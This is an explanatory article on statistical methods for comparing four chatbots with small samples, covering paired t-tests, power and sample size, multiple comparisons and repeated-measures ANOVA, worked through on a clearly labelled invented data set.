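# Comparing four chatbots with a few dozen participants: paired t-tests, multiple comparisons and non-significant results

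## What does a study learn when each participant rates four chatbots?

In a chatbot user study, people talk with one or more chatbots and then rate them, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, on qualities such as helpfulness or ease of use. Researchers run these studies to find out whether a new chatbot, or a new feature of an old one, suits people better than the alternatives. The samples are often small, around 20 to 40 people, because each session takes an hour or more and participants expect to be paid. The statistical methods for comparing four chatbots using a few dozen people's ratings are standard, but the results are easy to misread.

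### Everyone uses every chatbot

A researcher can compare chatbots by giving each one to a separate group of people or by having everyone use all of them. *Structure Matters* (2026) divided its 66 participants among three therapeutic chatbots, with 22 using Alpha, 23 using Beta and 21 using Gamma. In *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, Wang and colleagues (2026) had all 28 data science learners use every method. Each learner worked through four tasks, three with a different chatbot each and one by browsing Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. After each task, the learners rated the method they had just used on 7-point scales.

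In the study by Wang and colleagues, every participant uses and rates every chatbot. This is called a within-subjects or repeated-measures design, and it lets each person serve as their own comparison. Suppose one participant gives chatbot A a 7 and chatbot D a 6, while another gives A a 5 and D a 4. Their ratings of each chatbot differ by two points, perhaps because one of them rates more generously, but both rate A one point higher than D.

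Researchers choose the design for this reason. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, tested a chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user's facial expressions, with 20 people who each also used two ordinary chatbots. They picked a within-subjects design to reduce the variability between participants and make the study more sensitive. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a 2026 study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, reached the same choice after a pilot in which individual participants varied a great deal. And *MAESTRO* (2026), which had each participant book cinema tickets with four versions of an assistant, gives as its justification that "individual differences are controlled". (That is true of some individual differences only, as the arithmetic below makes clear.)

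Sessions get long when each participant rates four chatbots. *MAESTRO* took about 90 minutes per person. A rating may also depend on which chatbot came before, so researchers vary the order from one participant to the next.

### An invented study of 24 participants

It is easier to see what such a study can establish with a data set whose ingredients are all known. The one used here is invented; nobody ran this study. Twenty-four participants each use four chatbots, A, B, C and D, and rate each of them once on a 7-point scale. Every rating is the sum of three parts:

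rating = chatbot's mean + person effect + person-by-chatbot deviation

The person effect is how far a participant's ratings are above or below everyone else's, and it is the same for every chatbot. The deviation is how far the participant's rating of a particular chatbot is above or below what the other two parts would predict. In this data set, deviations for one chatbot are uncorrelated with deviations for another, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) differs between chatbots.

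| Chatbot | Mean rating | Variance of the deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 5.30 | 0.5 |
| C | 4.95 | 0.9 |
| D | 4.80 | 1.2 |

So A has the highest average and D the lowest, and people disagree more about C and D than about A and B.

This way of splitting up a rating is standard. The textbook chapter *Repeated-Measures Designs* uses essentially the same model, and warns that when each person rates each chatbot only once, the deviation mixes the person's lasting opinion of the chatbot with how that one conversation happened to go. If a participant marks D down, no analysis can show whether they have a lasting dislike of D's style or had one bad conversation with it. Separating the two would require each participant to have repeated conversations with the same chatbot.

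The study produces 96 ratings, but its sample size is N = 24 because the four ratings from each participant are not independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, treats the user as the unit of analysis even when each user contributes many observations.

### The vocabulary of a significance test

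These 24 people rated A 0.80 points higher than D on average, which needs no test to establish. But the researcher wants to know about people who were not in the study, and another 24 participants would have produced somewhat different averages. The researcher uses a significance test to judge whether the observed gap is larger than chance differences in who took part would readily produce.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that the average difference between A's and D's ratings is zero across the whole population of users. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. All tests here are two-sided, so a large difference in either direction counts as extreme. The researcher chooses a significance level, conventionally .05, before looking at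 the data, and calls a result significant if its p-value is below that level.

A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. At a significance level of .05, this happens in 5% of tests where no difference exists. A false negative is a non-significant result when a difference does exist. The probability of avoiding a false negative is the test's power, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of participants, among other things.

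A p-value is a probability of data, calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Krishnamachari stresses that a small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, whereas a large one is only an absence of evidence against it.

A confidence interval provides more information than whether a result is significant. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The 95% interval for A's advantage over D is 0.25 to 1.35 points on a 7-point scale. The data are therefore compatible with an advantage that few users would notice and with one of more than a point.

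### The paired t-test

The paired t-test is a test of whether the average of the participants' own differences between two chatbots is zero. It reduces each participant to one number. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), for instance, had 41 people rate two systems that match users with a language model, and took for each person the rating of one system minus the rating of the other. (Its authors then applied a rank-based test to those differences instead of a t-test, but the subtraction is the same.)

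For A and D in the invented study, the subtraction gives 24 differences. Their mean is 5.60 − 4.80 = 0.80. The standard deviation of the differences, which is the square root of their variance, is 1.30. It measures how much the rating gap between the two chatbots varies from one participant to another. It would be zero if every participant rated A exactly 0.80 points higher than D.

A mean of 24 differences is steadier than a single difference, because high and low values partly cancel. Its own standard deviation over repeated studies, known as the standard error, is smaller by a factor of the square root of N. Here that is 1.30 / √24, or 0.27. The t statistic is the mean difference counted in standard errors:

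t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

For A against D this gives t = 3.01. If the null hypothesis is true and the differences are roughly bell-shaped, t follows Student's t distribution with N − 1 = 23 degrees of freedom. (There are 23 because the mean and any 23 of the differences determine the last one.) In that case, t would fall beyond 2.07 in either direction by chance in 5% of studies, and beyond 3.01 in about 0.6%, so p = .006.

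Three things in the formula can make a difference significant: a large gap, agreement among participants about the gap, and a large number of participants. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

### Why pairing usually helps

The same ratings would give a different t if A and D had come from two separate groups. The reason lies in a short piece of algebra. Take two ratings X and Y, each measured from its own mean. Expanding the square gives (X − Y)² = X² + Y² − 2XY, and averaging over people turns this into

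Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when people who rate one chatbot highly also tend to rate the other highly. When the same people rate both chatbots, the variance of the difference between their ratings is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With separate groups, the person who rated X is unrelated to the person who rated Y, so the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is just the sum.

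If P is the variance of the person effects, the invented ratings of A have variance P + 0.5 and those of D have variance P + 1.2. A participant's two ratings share only the person effect, so their covariance is P. The formula then gives the variance of the difference as (P + 0.5) + (P + 1.2) − 2P = 1.7, and its square root is the 1.30 used above. Because P cancels, the paired comparison is unaffected by how much participants vary in their general tendency to rate high or low.

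The two deviation variances, 0.5 and 1.2, remain. Pairing removes a person's general leniency but not their particular taste, so the phrase "individual differences are controlled" overstates what pairing does. This matters for the exercise-coaching study, where the researchers added questions after their pilot about how empathetic each participant wanted a coach to be. That preference is a matter of taste, so a within-subjects design does not remove it.

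The benefit of pairing depends on the size of P. Suppose P is 1.0 in the invented study. Four separate groups of 24 people, 96 in all, would then give t = 2.04 for A against D, while the paired study gives t = 3.01 with only 24. For A against C, separate groups would give t = 1.73 (p ≈ .09, not significant), while the paired t is 2.69. Each separate group would need more than 50 people to match the precision of the paired comparison of A and D.

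The textbook chapter gives a deliberately exaggerated example. Four learners need 2, 10, 22 and 30 attempts to master a task under one treatment, and 7, 13, 30 and 34 under another. The means are 16 and 21, a small difference when individual scores range from 2 to 34. A test that treats the scores as coming from eight unrelated learners gives t = 0.55, which is far from significant. But all four learners needed more attempts under the second treatment, by 5, 3, 8 and 4, and a paired test gives t = 4.63.

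With real ratings, the gain from pairing is more ordinary. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their general trust in automation before the study and their trust in one particular chatbot after using it. The means were 3.57 and 3.85, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.55, and the paired test gave t = 4.49. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.48 for the differences and a correlation of about 0.64 between a person's two ratings. Two separate groups of 60 with the same means and standard deviations would have produced t = 2.69. The difference between the two t values shows how much a moderately strong correlation helps, but the study did not compare two chatbots, and the correlation between ratings of rival chatbots may well be different.

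Pairing doesn't always help. If the covariance is zero, the variance of the difference is no smaller than with separate groups, and the paired test has fewer degrees of freedom, which slightly increases the t needed for significance (from 2.01 to 2.07 with 24 people per chatbot). A negative covariance would make the variance larger than with separate groups. This could happen if participants treated the ratings as a contest and marked one chatbot down to praise another.

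Papers commonly print the mean and standard deviation for each chatbot but leave out the standard deviation of the differences, which a reader needs to check a paired t-test. Wang and colleagues report that their community-based chatbot scored 6.43 for ease of use (standard deviation 0.63) and that a stripped-down version of it scored 6.25 (standard deviation 0.70). With 28 participants, a paired t-test would give t = 1.0 if the two sets of ratings were uncorrelated, and t = 2.2, which is significant, if their correlation was 0.8. Wang and colleagues used a rank-based test and found no significant difference, but a reader could not work that out from the printed means and standard deviations.

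### Six comparisons and two tempting readings

Four chatbots make six pairs. For each pair, the standard deviation of the differences is the square root of the sum of the two chatbots' deviation variances, and the remaining quantities come from the formula for t.

| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences | t (23 degrees of freedom) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.47 | .155 |
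| A − C | 0.65 | 1.18 | 2.69 | .013 |
| A − D | 0.80 | 1.30 | 3.01 | .006 |
| B − C | 0.35 | 1.18 | 1.45 | .161 |
| B − D | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.88 | .073 |
| C − D | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.51 | .617 |

The p-values depend on how much participants agree as well as on the size of the gaps. B leads C by more than A leads B, but the p-value for B against C is slightly higher because participants agree less about C. Participants disagree most about D, and B's lead of 0.50 points over D fell short of the 0.55 needed for significance.

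Many researchers would summarise this table by saying that A beats C and D, and that B, C and D are the same. Published papers contain similar sentences. *Structure Matters*, which compared three separate groups, reports that Alpha outperformed Beta and Gamma, "which were similar". *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which compares human ratings of chatbot conversations with ratings by AI judges, even has a column headed "Equal?" beside its paired t-tests. The entry is "Yes" for one quality on which the humans averaged 3.19 and the AI judges 3.41 over 32 conversations (p = .30).

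The claim that A beats C and D is based on two p-values below .05 and may well be right. But these are the best two results out of six. Each test has its own chance of a false positive, so making multiple comparisons raises the chance of at least one above the 5% that a reader will have in mind.

The claim that B, C and D are the same is much less well supported, because a p-value above .05 doesn't show that two chatbots are the same. If it did, A and B would be the same (p = .155), and so would B and D (p = .073). A and D would then also have to be the same, but that pair has the strongest evidence of a difference in the table. For the three non-significant comparisons among B, C and D, 24 people were too few to reliably distinguish gaps of this size from zero, a problem known as low power.

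## How small a difference can a few dozen participants detect?

In the invented study, B's average rating was half a point higher than D's, but the difference was not significant. Interpreting this result depends on the study's power, which is how often a study with 24 participants would find a significant difference if the true difference were half a point. Power varies with the size of the difference, so the same study may be almost certain to detect a gap of two points and very unlikely to detect a gap of a fifth of a point. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which means they would miss a real difference of the chosen size one time in five.

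### From a difference to a number of participants

Statistical power depends on how much participants agree as well as on the size of the gap, so power calculations use the standardised difference, d_z, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, advises psychologists with no better information to plan for a d_z of 0.4, roughly the average in large replication projects. At that value, about two thirds of participants favour the chatbot with the higher average rating.

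The number of participants follows from how t behaves. The t statistic equals the observed d_z times √N, so over repeated studies it varies around the true d_z times √N, with a standard deviation of about 1. In a large sample, a result is significant at the .05 level when t passes 1.96. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the centre of the distribution has to lie 0.84 above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d_z × √N has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80. Solving for N gives

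N = (z for the significance level + z for power)² / d_z²

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Small studies need slightly more people, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few participants. Adding half the square of the first z, here 1.9 people, is a good correction.

For a d_z of 0.4, the formula gives 7.85 / 0.16 = 49.1, and the correction brings this to 51.0. An exact calculation gives slightly more than 51, so the study needs 52 people, which is also Brysbaert's figure. With six comparisons, the simplest adjustment is to test each pair at .05/6, or .0083. This raises the first z from 1.96 to 2.64, and the study then needs 80 people.

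Most researchers know roughly how many people they can get, so they start from that number and calculate the smallest effect they can detect. The table gives the smallest d_z that a paired t-test detects with 80% power.

| Participants | Smallest d_z at the .05 level | Smallest d_z at .05/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 52 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
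| 80 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If the true d_z is 0.4, a study with 24 participants has 47% power at the .05 level, so it is slightly more likely to miss the difference than to find it. At .05/6, its power is about 20%.

### Back to points on the scale

Multiplying d_z by the standard deviation of the differences converts it to points, which are easier to interpret. For A and B, where that standard deviation is 1.00, the study has 80% power to detect a true gap of 0.60 points. For C and D, whose differences varied more across participants, the gap must be 0.87 points for the same power. With a significance threshold of .05/6, these figures rise to 0.77 and 1.11. A study like this will usually detect a gap of about one point but will often miss a gap of half a point.

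The same conversion works for published studies, if a reader is willing to guess the correlation between ratings. In the study of data science learners by Wang and colleagues, two chatbots' ease-of-use ratings were 0.18 points apart. With 28 participants, a paired t-test has 80% power for a d_z of 0.55. That is 0.52 points if the two sets of ratings were uncorrelated and 0.23 points if their correlation was 0.8. The observed gap was smaller than either. (The figures for the study's own rank-based test would differ a little.)

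Someone planning a study has to make a similar guess. If two chatbots' ratings have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the differences is s × √(2(1 − r)). Suppose s is 1.2 points and the researcher wants to detect a half-point gap at the .05 level. The study needs 48 people if the correlation is 0.5, but only 21 if it is 0.8. Since few papers report this correlation, it makes sense to try several values and plan for one of the lower ones.

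People also make mistakes here when they use power software. Brysbaert describes a user of G*Power, a free program for these calculations, who enters a difference of 0.4 and a correlation of .95 and gets a required sample of only 8 participants. The program treats 0.4 as the gap divided by the standard deviation of the *ratings*. With a correlation that high, this corresponds to a d_z of 1.26, which is a very large effect. If the user meant a d_z of 0.4, the study still needs 52 participants.

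### Four chatbots need more people, not fewer

G*Power can also make it seem that a study needs fewer participants when it compares more chatbots. Brysbaert used it to calculate the sample size for a repeated-measures analysis of variance, the usual overall test of whether any of the conditions differ, while holding the program's measure of effect size constant. The result was 52 people for two conditions, 42 for three, 36 for four and 32 for five.

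These numbers are misleading for two reasons. First, the user holds the effect size constant, but adding a condition that falls between the existing ones usually lowers it. Second, the calculation covers only the overall test, whereas a researcher comparing four chatbots normally wants to know which ones differ. Brysbaert simulated studies with three within-subject conditions and required the relevant pairwise comparisons to be significant as well. If one condition differs from two equal ones by a d_z of 0.4, the study needs 75 people. If two conditions differ by 0.4 and the third is halfway between them, it needs about 300, because neighbouring conditions are then only 0.2 apart. Brysbaert's tables stop at three conditions, but four evenly spaced chatbots would be even harder to rank.

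Recent studies often base their sample size on the overall test. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an experiment on whether people perform better when they believe AI is helping them, calculated a sample size of 28 using G*Power's default settings for three measurements and a medium effect. Brysbaert's table gives 50 participants for three conditions when one differs from the other two by a d_z of 0.5, which is also usually labelled medium.

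*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods meant to help language models grasp what users believe and want. It recruited 50 people to compare four methods, more than the 37 required by its sample-size calculation for the Friedman test, an overall test based on ranks. With 50 people, a paired t-test comparing two of the methods at .05/6 has 80% power only if d_z is at least 0.51. The paper found no strong preferences and concluded that any differences were probably subtle. That conclusion is fair if "subtle" can include differences of nearly half a standard deviation.

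### How many participants studies have

Most of the evidence on sample sizes comes from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, went through every paper from the 2014 conference. Among the 560 user studies that reported a sample size, the most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% had fewer than 30. By the table above, a study with 12 people can reliably detect only a d_z of about 0.9 or larger, even with a single comparison.

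Caine also calculated that a typical in-person, within-subjects experiment, with 17 participants, had a power of 0.49 "to find a large effect". That figure looks too low. With 17 participants, the power is 0.49 for a d_z of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, and about 0.87 for a d_z of 0.8, conventionally a large one. These experiments would therefore usually detect a large difference but miss a medium one about half the time.

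Samples were somewhat larger a few years later. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract statistics from the 1,692 quantitative papers that CHI published between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 599 reported usable effect sizes. The median sample was 28.5 for within-subjects designs and 50 for designs with separate groups. Power analysis seems to have been rare, at least in earlier years. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count by Eiselmayer and colleagues, who found it in only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers.

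Ortloff and colleagues wanted to give researchers realistic effect sizes for planning studies. They converted each paper's effects to correlations, sorted the papers into thirds, and took the median of each third as the typical small, medium or large effect. For within-subjects designs these correlations were 0.12, 0.32 and 0.72, which they also express as standardised mean differences of 0.19, 0.52 and 1.38.

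It would be a mistake to put 0.52 into the formula for a paired test and recruit the 31 people it gives. These values were converted from correlations and are not d_z, and about a fifth of the effects came from tests of unclear design that the analysis counted as within-subjects. More importantly, the published effects are probably too large. Ortloff and colleagues recommend adding a buffer because some papers report effect sizes only for significant results, and papers without significant results are harder to publish.

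Research on language systems had much the same problem. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined human ratings of language systems in 41 papers from a 2019 conference. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 texts. That design was underpowered to detect differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, under the more typical of two sets of assumptions about how much raters and texts vary. A difference of 0.2 is equivalent to 1.2 points on a 7-point scale, which is more than the gap between the best and worst chatbots in the invented study.

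A study can have many ratings but few participants. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each rated ten models on 62 questions, giving 29,140 ratings. According to the paper, 47 was the most people who could be recruited for such a long task, and statistical power was not a constraint. But its power calculation for comparing two models treats the 62 questions as the sample. That calculation is suitable for testing whether a difference would hold for other questions put to the same 47 people. The power to test whether it would hold for other people depends on the number of participants.

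### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Low power makes a study more likely to miss real differences and to overestimate the ones it detects. With 24 participants, a paired t-test is significant at the .05 level only if the observed d_z is at least 0.42. If the true d_z is 0.4, every significant result in the right direction overstates it, and a study that observed exactly 0.4 would be non-significant.

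In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) measure this with two quantities. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. To calculate either, the researcher must assume a true difference, which Gelman and Carlin say should come from outside the study, such as from earlier research.

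In the invented study, the differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 1.00. With 24 participants, the standard error is 0.20, and an observed gap has to reach 0.42 points to be significant. The table shows what would happen if the study were repeated many times, for four possible sizes of A's true lead over B.

| True lead of A, in points | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results favouring B |
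|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.46 | 9.2 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.40 | 47% | 0.57 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.67 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The true lead in the bottom row is twelve times that in the top row, yet the average significant gap is less than one and a half times as large. Significant gaps in this study tend to be about half a point whether A's true lead is small or large, so their size is weak evidence about how much better A is. Their direction is more reliable, because a wrong sign is a serious possibility only when power is close to its minimum of 5%. Gelman and Carlin likewise find that sign errors start to matter below about 10% power and exaggeration below about 50%.

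Even with a large sample, a significant result can overstate a tiny effect or have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents (p = .015). Known influences on the sex ratio are mostly around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one percentage point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

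Some statisticians doubt that researchers should report these quantities. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, argues that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) calls the idea of a sign error "conceptually incoherent" and would rather teach people about critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that can be significant. In a reply published with that post, Gelman still recommends the calculations and says that researchers should do some design analysis before any study.

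The disagreement matters less than it sounds for a chatbot study, because both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. Lakens's suggestion is easier to follow, because researchers can report, without guessing the true difference, that no observed gap between A and B below 0.42 points could have been significant. The exaggeration ratio indicates how large the inflation could be, but its accuracy depends on the assumed difference, and a sceptic who assumes a tiny one can make any finding look absurd. The ratio is also an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study, so dividing one study's result by it doesn't give a corrected estimate.

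### Choosing the number of participants

The best starting point is usually the smallest difference that would matter to someone. Suppose a company would switch from D to B for a gain of half a point but not for less. With a standard deviation of 1.30 for the differences, half a point is a d_z of 0.38. Detecting it with 80% power takes 56 people for a single comparison and 86 at .05/6. (Showing that a difference is *smaller* than half a point is a separate problem with its own sample sizes.)

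A pilot study is a poor substitute for this judgement. Brysbaert gives the example of studies of whether older adults know more words than younger ones. They generally do, but estimates from studies with about 20 participants ranged from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old. A researcher who planned the main study around one such estimate could end up with almost any sample size. The estimates that people act on will also tend to be too large, because a promising pilot is more likely to lead to a main study.

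When the number of participants is already fixed, researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate the smallest effect their study could detect. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an exercise app with a language-model coach, does this for its 54 participants. The smallest detectable standardised effect was 0.39 for changes within the same person and 0.78 for differences between two groups of 27. The paper therefore treats its within-person improvements as adequately powered and its comparisons between groups as underpowered.

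*Visualizing Placement Proposals for Window Arrangement in Mixed Reality* (2026), a study unrelated to chatbots, had 24 participants and corrected for six pairwise comparisons. Its sensitivity analysis gives a smallest detectable d_z of about 0.73 for a rank-based test, close to the 0.77 for a paired t-test. According to the paper, its smaller effects should be treated as tentative.

A sensitivity analysis should not use the difference that the study happened to observe. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), which compared two groups of ten people, calculated its power at the observed difference of 0.89 standard deviations and got 47%. Power calculated this way adds nothing to the p-value. A result at the .05 threshold always has a power of about 50%, and a less significant result always has less, so any non-significant study will appear to have been too small. The paper also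 states that 80% power would require 21 people per group at the observed difference but about 64 at a medium one, which shows how much the required sample size depends on a single noisy estimate. Card and colleagues also warn against using the observed difference.

Formulas are less useful when ratings are whole numbers that bunch near the top of the scale, or when the planned analysis is more complicated than a t-test. In these cases, the researcher can estimate power by simulation. As in the invented study, the researcher assumes means for the four chatbots, a spread of person effects and a spread of deviations. A short program then draws 24 artificial participants, rounds their ratings to whole numbers from 1 to 7, runs the planned tests and records which were significant. After a few thousand repetitions, the power of each test is estimated by the share of repetitions in which it was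 significant in the right direction.

Card and colleagues describe this procedure in general terms and give a simple example. If 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another, a study that asks 100 people which they prefer has more than 80% power, and one that asks 25 has about 30%. A simulation is realistic only if its assumptions about how people vary are realistic, so Pandita and Welty (2026) resample real ratings from large data sets that identify each rater. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, they use these ratings to work out how many texts, and how many ratings per text, an evaluation needs.

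Researchers can also use interim results to decide when to stop, provided they set the rules beforehand. If a researcher tests at the .05 level after 32 participants, and tests again after 64 if the first result isn't significant, there are two chances at a false positive. The overall false positive rate rises to about 8%. A sequential design prevents this by using a stricter level for each test. Under a rule devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock, a study with two equally spaced tests uses .029 both times, which keeps the overall rate at 5%.

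If the true d_z is 0.4, about half of such studies can stop at 32 participants, and the average study uses 48. A fixed design needs 52. The sequential design has somewhat more power, but the researcher has to be ready to pay for 64 participants. With six pairs of chatbots, the significance levels have to be stricter still. Each interim analysis should also come when every order of chatbots has been used equally often. A study that stops early because of a striking result tends to overestimate the effect.

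### When a few dozen people are all there is

Many researchers would reply that they can't afford samples of 52 or 86 participants, and that the field publishes small samples. Caine makes a good case for some patience with small samples. There is no size at which a sample becomes valid, and each extra participant adds less than the one before. New technologies often have no earlier data on which to base a power analysis. A small study can still reveal the most obvious problems with a design.

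These points are all true, and they are reasons to run small studies, but they don't show that small studies can detect small differences. A d_z of 0.4 is just as hard to detect with 24 people when every other paper also had 24. Caine warns that a sample size is not appropriate just because many others have used it. Even so, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* cites Caine's survey to justify its own sample as larger than is common, though it gives the survey's median as 20 rather than 18.

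A researcher with a fixed budget can detect smaller differences by testing fewer comparisons. If the main question is whether the new chatbot beats the current one, naming that comparison in advance and testing only it at the .05 level lowers the smallest detectable d_z with 24 people from 0.77 to 0.60. Dropping the other two chatbots would also shorten each session. The researcher could use the time saved to run more participants or to have each participant hold more conversations, which can make each person's ratings less noisy.

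Researchers can also detect smaller differences by combining studies. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) tested a programming tool in an original experiment with 21 participants and two replications with 8 and 21. None of the three had much power alone, but together they had 50 participants, enough for a paired t-test to detect a d_z of about 0.4 at the .05 level if the replications are similar enough to pool. This only works if small studies report their means, standard deviations and standard deviations of the differences for every comparison, including the non-significant ones. Otherwise, the pooled estimate will be too large because the results selected for publication exaggerate the differences.

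## What goes wrong when all six pairs are tested separately?

A's significant leads over C (p = .013) and D (p = .006) came from a set of six tests, which is more likely than a single test to contain a false positive. Many researchers run one overall test first to address this, but it helps less than they tend to think.

### Six chances of a false positive

With k chatbots there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four chatbots make six. If all four are equally good, each test has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of all six coming out non-significant would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which would leave a 26% chance of at least one false positive. This is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a defined set of tests.

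The actual chance of at least one false positive with four chatbots is about 20%, because the pairs share chatbots. If the 24 participants happen to have unusually good conversations with A, A's average rises against B, C and D, so false positives tend to occur together. The average number per study is 0.30 whether or not the tests are related (six tests at .05 each), but studies with any false positives average about 1.5, compared with 1.1 if the tests were independent. A's beating two chatbots instead of one is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a single lucky run for A could produce both results.

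The formula for independent tests overestimates the chance of at least one false positive, and the gap widens as conditions are added. According to OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means*, an experiment with 12 conditions whose true means are equal has 66 comparisons and about a 70% chance of at least one false positive. The formula gives 97%.

Testing only the largest gap after looking at the averages doesn't avoid the problem. The textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons Among Treatment Means* describes five conditions with no true differences, where chance has pushed one of the ten pairs far apart. A researcher who chooses one pair in advance has a 1 in 10 chance of picking that pair, but one who looks first and tests the biggest difference is certain to pick it, and has in effect made all ten comparisons by eye. The same applies to someone who looks at the four chatbot averages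 and then runs a single t-test on A and D.

Planning all six tests in advance doesn't help either. In a discussion among statisticians collected on East Carolina University's *Pairwise Comparisons* page, the psychologist T. A. Ryan points out that planning lowers the risk only if it leads the researcher to run fewer tests.

### Thirty tests from five rating scales

Participants usually rate several qualities. If they rate each chatbot on helpfulness, ease of use, trust, enjoyment and willingness to use it again, comparing six pairs on all five scales takes thirty tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, those tests will produce an average of 1.5 false positives if the chatbots are really equal.

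The chance of at least one false positive depends on how closely the five scales are related. If they were independent, each with a 20% risk, the chance would be 68%. If each participant gave the same rating on all five, the chance would stay at 20%. Real scales are somewhere in between, since someone who finds a chatbot helpful will usually also say they'd use it again.

Correcting the six tests within each scale doesn't control the error rate across all the scales. Howell's *Multiple Comparisons with Repeated Measures* describes the same problem in a study that compares groups at four points in time. A correction can hold the error rate at 5% for each time point, but the rate for the whole study still approaches 20%. With five scales, it could approach 25%.

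This raises the question of which tests belong to the same family. Karl Wuensch, a psychologist at East Carolina, asks in the same discussion why the family should be one experiment rather than every test in the paper, or every test the department runs in a decade. Another contributor jokingly proposes a "careerwise error rate", under which senior researchers would eventually have to stop testing hypotheses. Ryan concedes there are no easy answers.

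In a chatbot study, the researcher can choose the family of tests by looking at the claim they want to make. If they would call one chatbot better than another after a win on any of the five scales, the family includes all thirty tests, because any of them could lead to a false claim. If they named helpfulness as the main outcome beforehand and would base the claim only on that, the family has six tests. The paper can still report the other scales as exploratory results.

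### A single test of all four chatbots

An overall test compares all four chatbots at once, so it has only one chance of a false positive. The usual choice for this design is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA).

ANOVA splits each rating's distance from the overall average, 5.16, into the three parts used to build the data set: the participant's generosity, the chatbot's standing and a remainder. Suppose a participant's four ratings average 5.75, 0.59 above the overall average. D's average is 4.80, so we would expect this person to give D about 4.80 + 0.59 = 5.39. If they give it a 4, the remainder is −1.39.

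Squaring each of these parts and summing over all 96 ratings gives three sums of squares that add up to the total variation. The figures below use a variance of 1.0 for the person effects, as in the earlier comparison with separate groups.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 109.8 | 23 | 4.775 |
| Chatbots | 9.3 | 3 | 3.095 |
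| Remainder | 53.5 | 69 | 0.775 |
| Total | 172.6 | 95 | |

Each mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, which are 3 for the four chatbot averages and 23 × 3 = 69 for the remainder.

The test statistic, F, is the mean square for chatbots divided by the mean square for the remainder:

F = 3.095 / 0.775 = 3.99

If the chatbots are equally good, both mean squares estimate how much ratings vary after allowing for each participant's generosity, so F should be close to 1. With 3 and 69 degrees of freedom, F would exceed 2.74 by chance in 5% of studies. It would exceed the observed value of 3.99 in about 1.1%, so p = .011. This is evidence against the idea that all four chatbots are equally good.

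The participants' row accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation, but it isn't used to calculate F. Pairing helps a t-test in the same way. If the ratings had come from four separate groups of 24 people, the variation among participants would have stayed in the remainder, and F would have been only 1.74 (p = .16).

### Sphericity

Repeated-measures ANOVA assumes sphericity, meaning that the differences between every pair of chatbots have the same variance. A single paired t-test doesn't need this assumption. Lane (2016), in *The assumption of sphericity in repeated-measures designs*, gives an example with three treatments. The scores on each treatment have a variance of 10, and each pair of treatments has a covariance of 6. The variance of every difference is then 10 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 8, so sphericity holds.

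The assumption that the variance of the differences is the same for all six pairs doesn't hold exactly in the invented study. The variance ranges from 1.0 for A and B to 2.1 for C and D.

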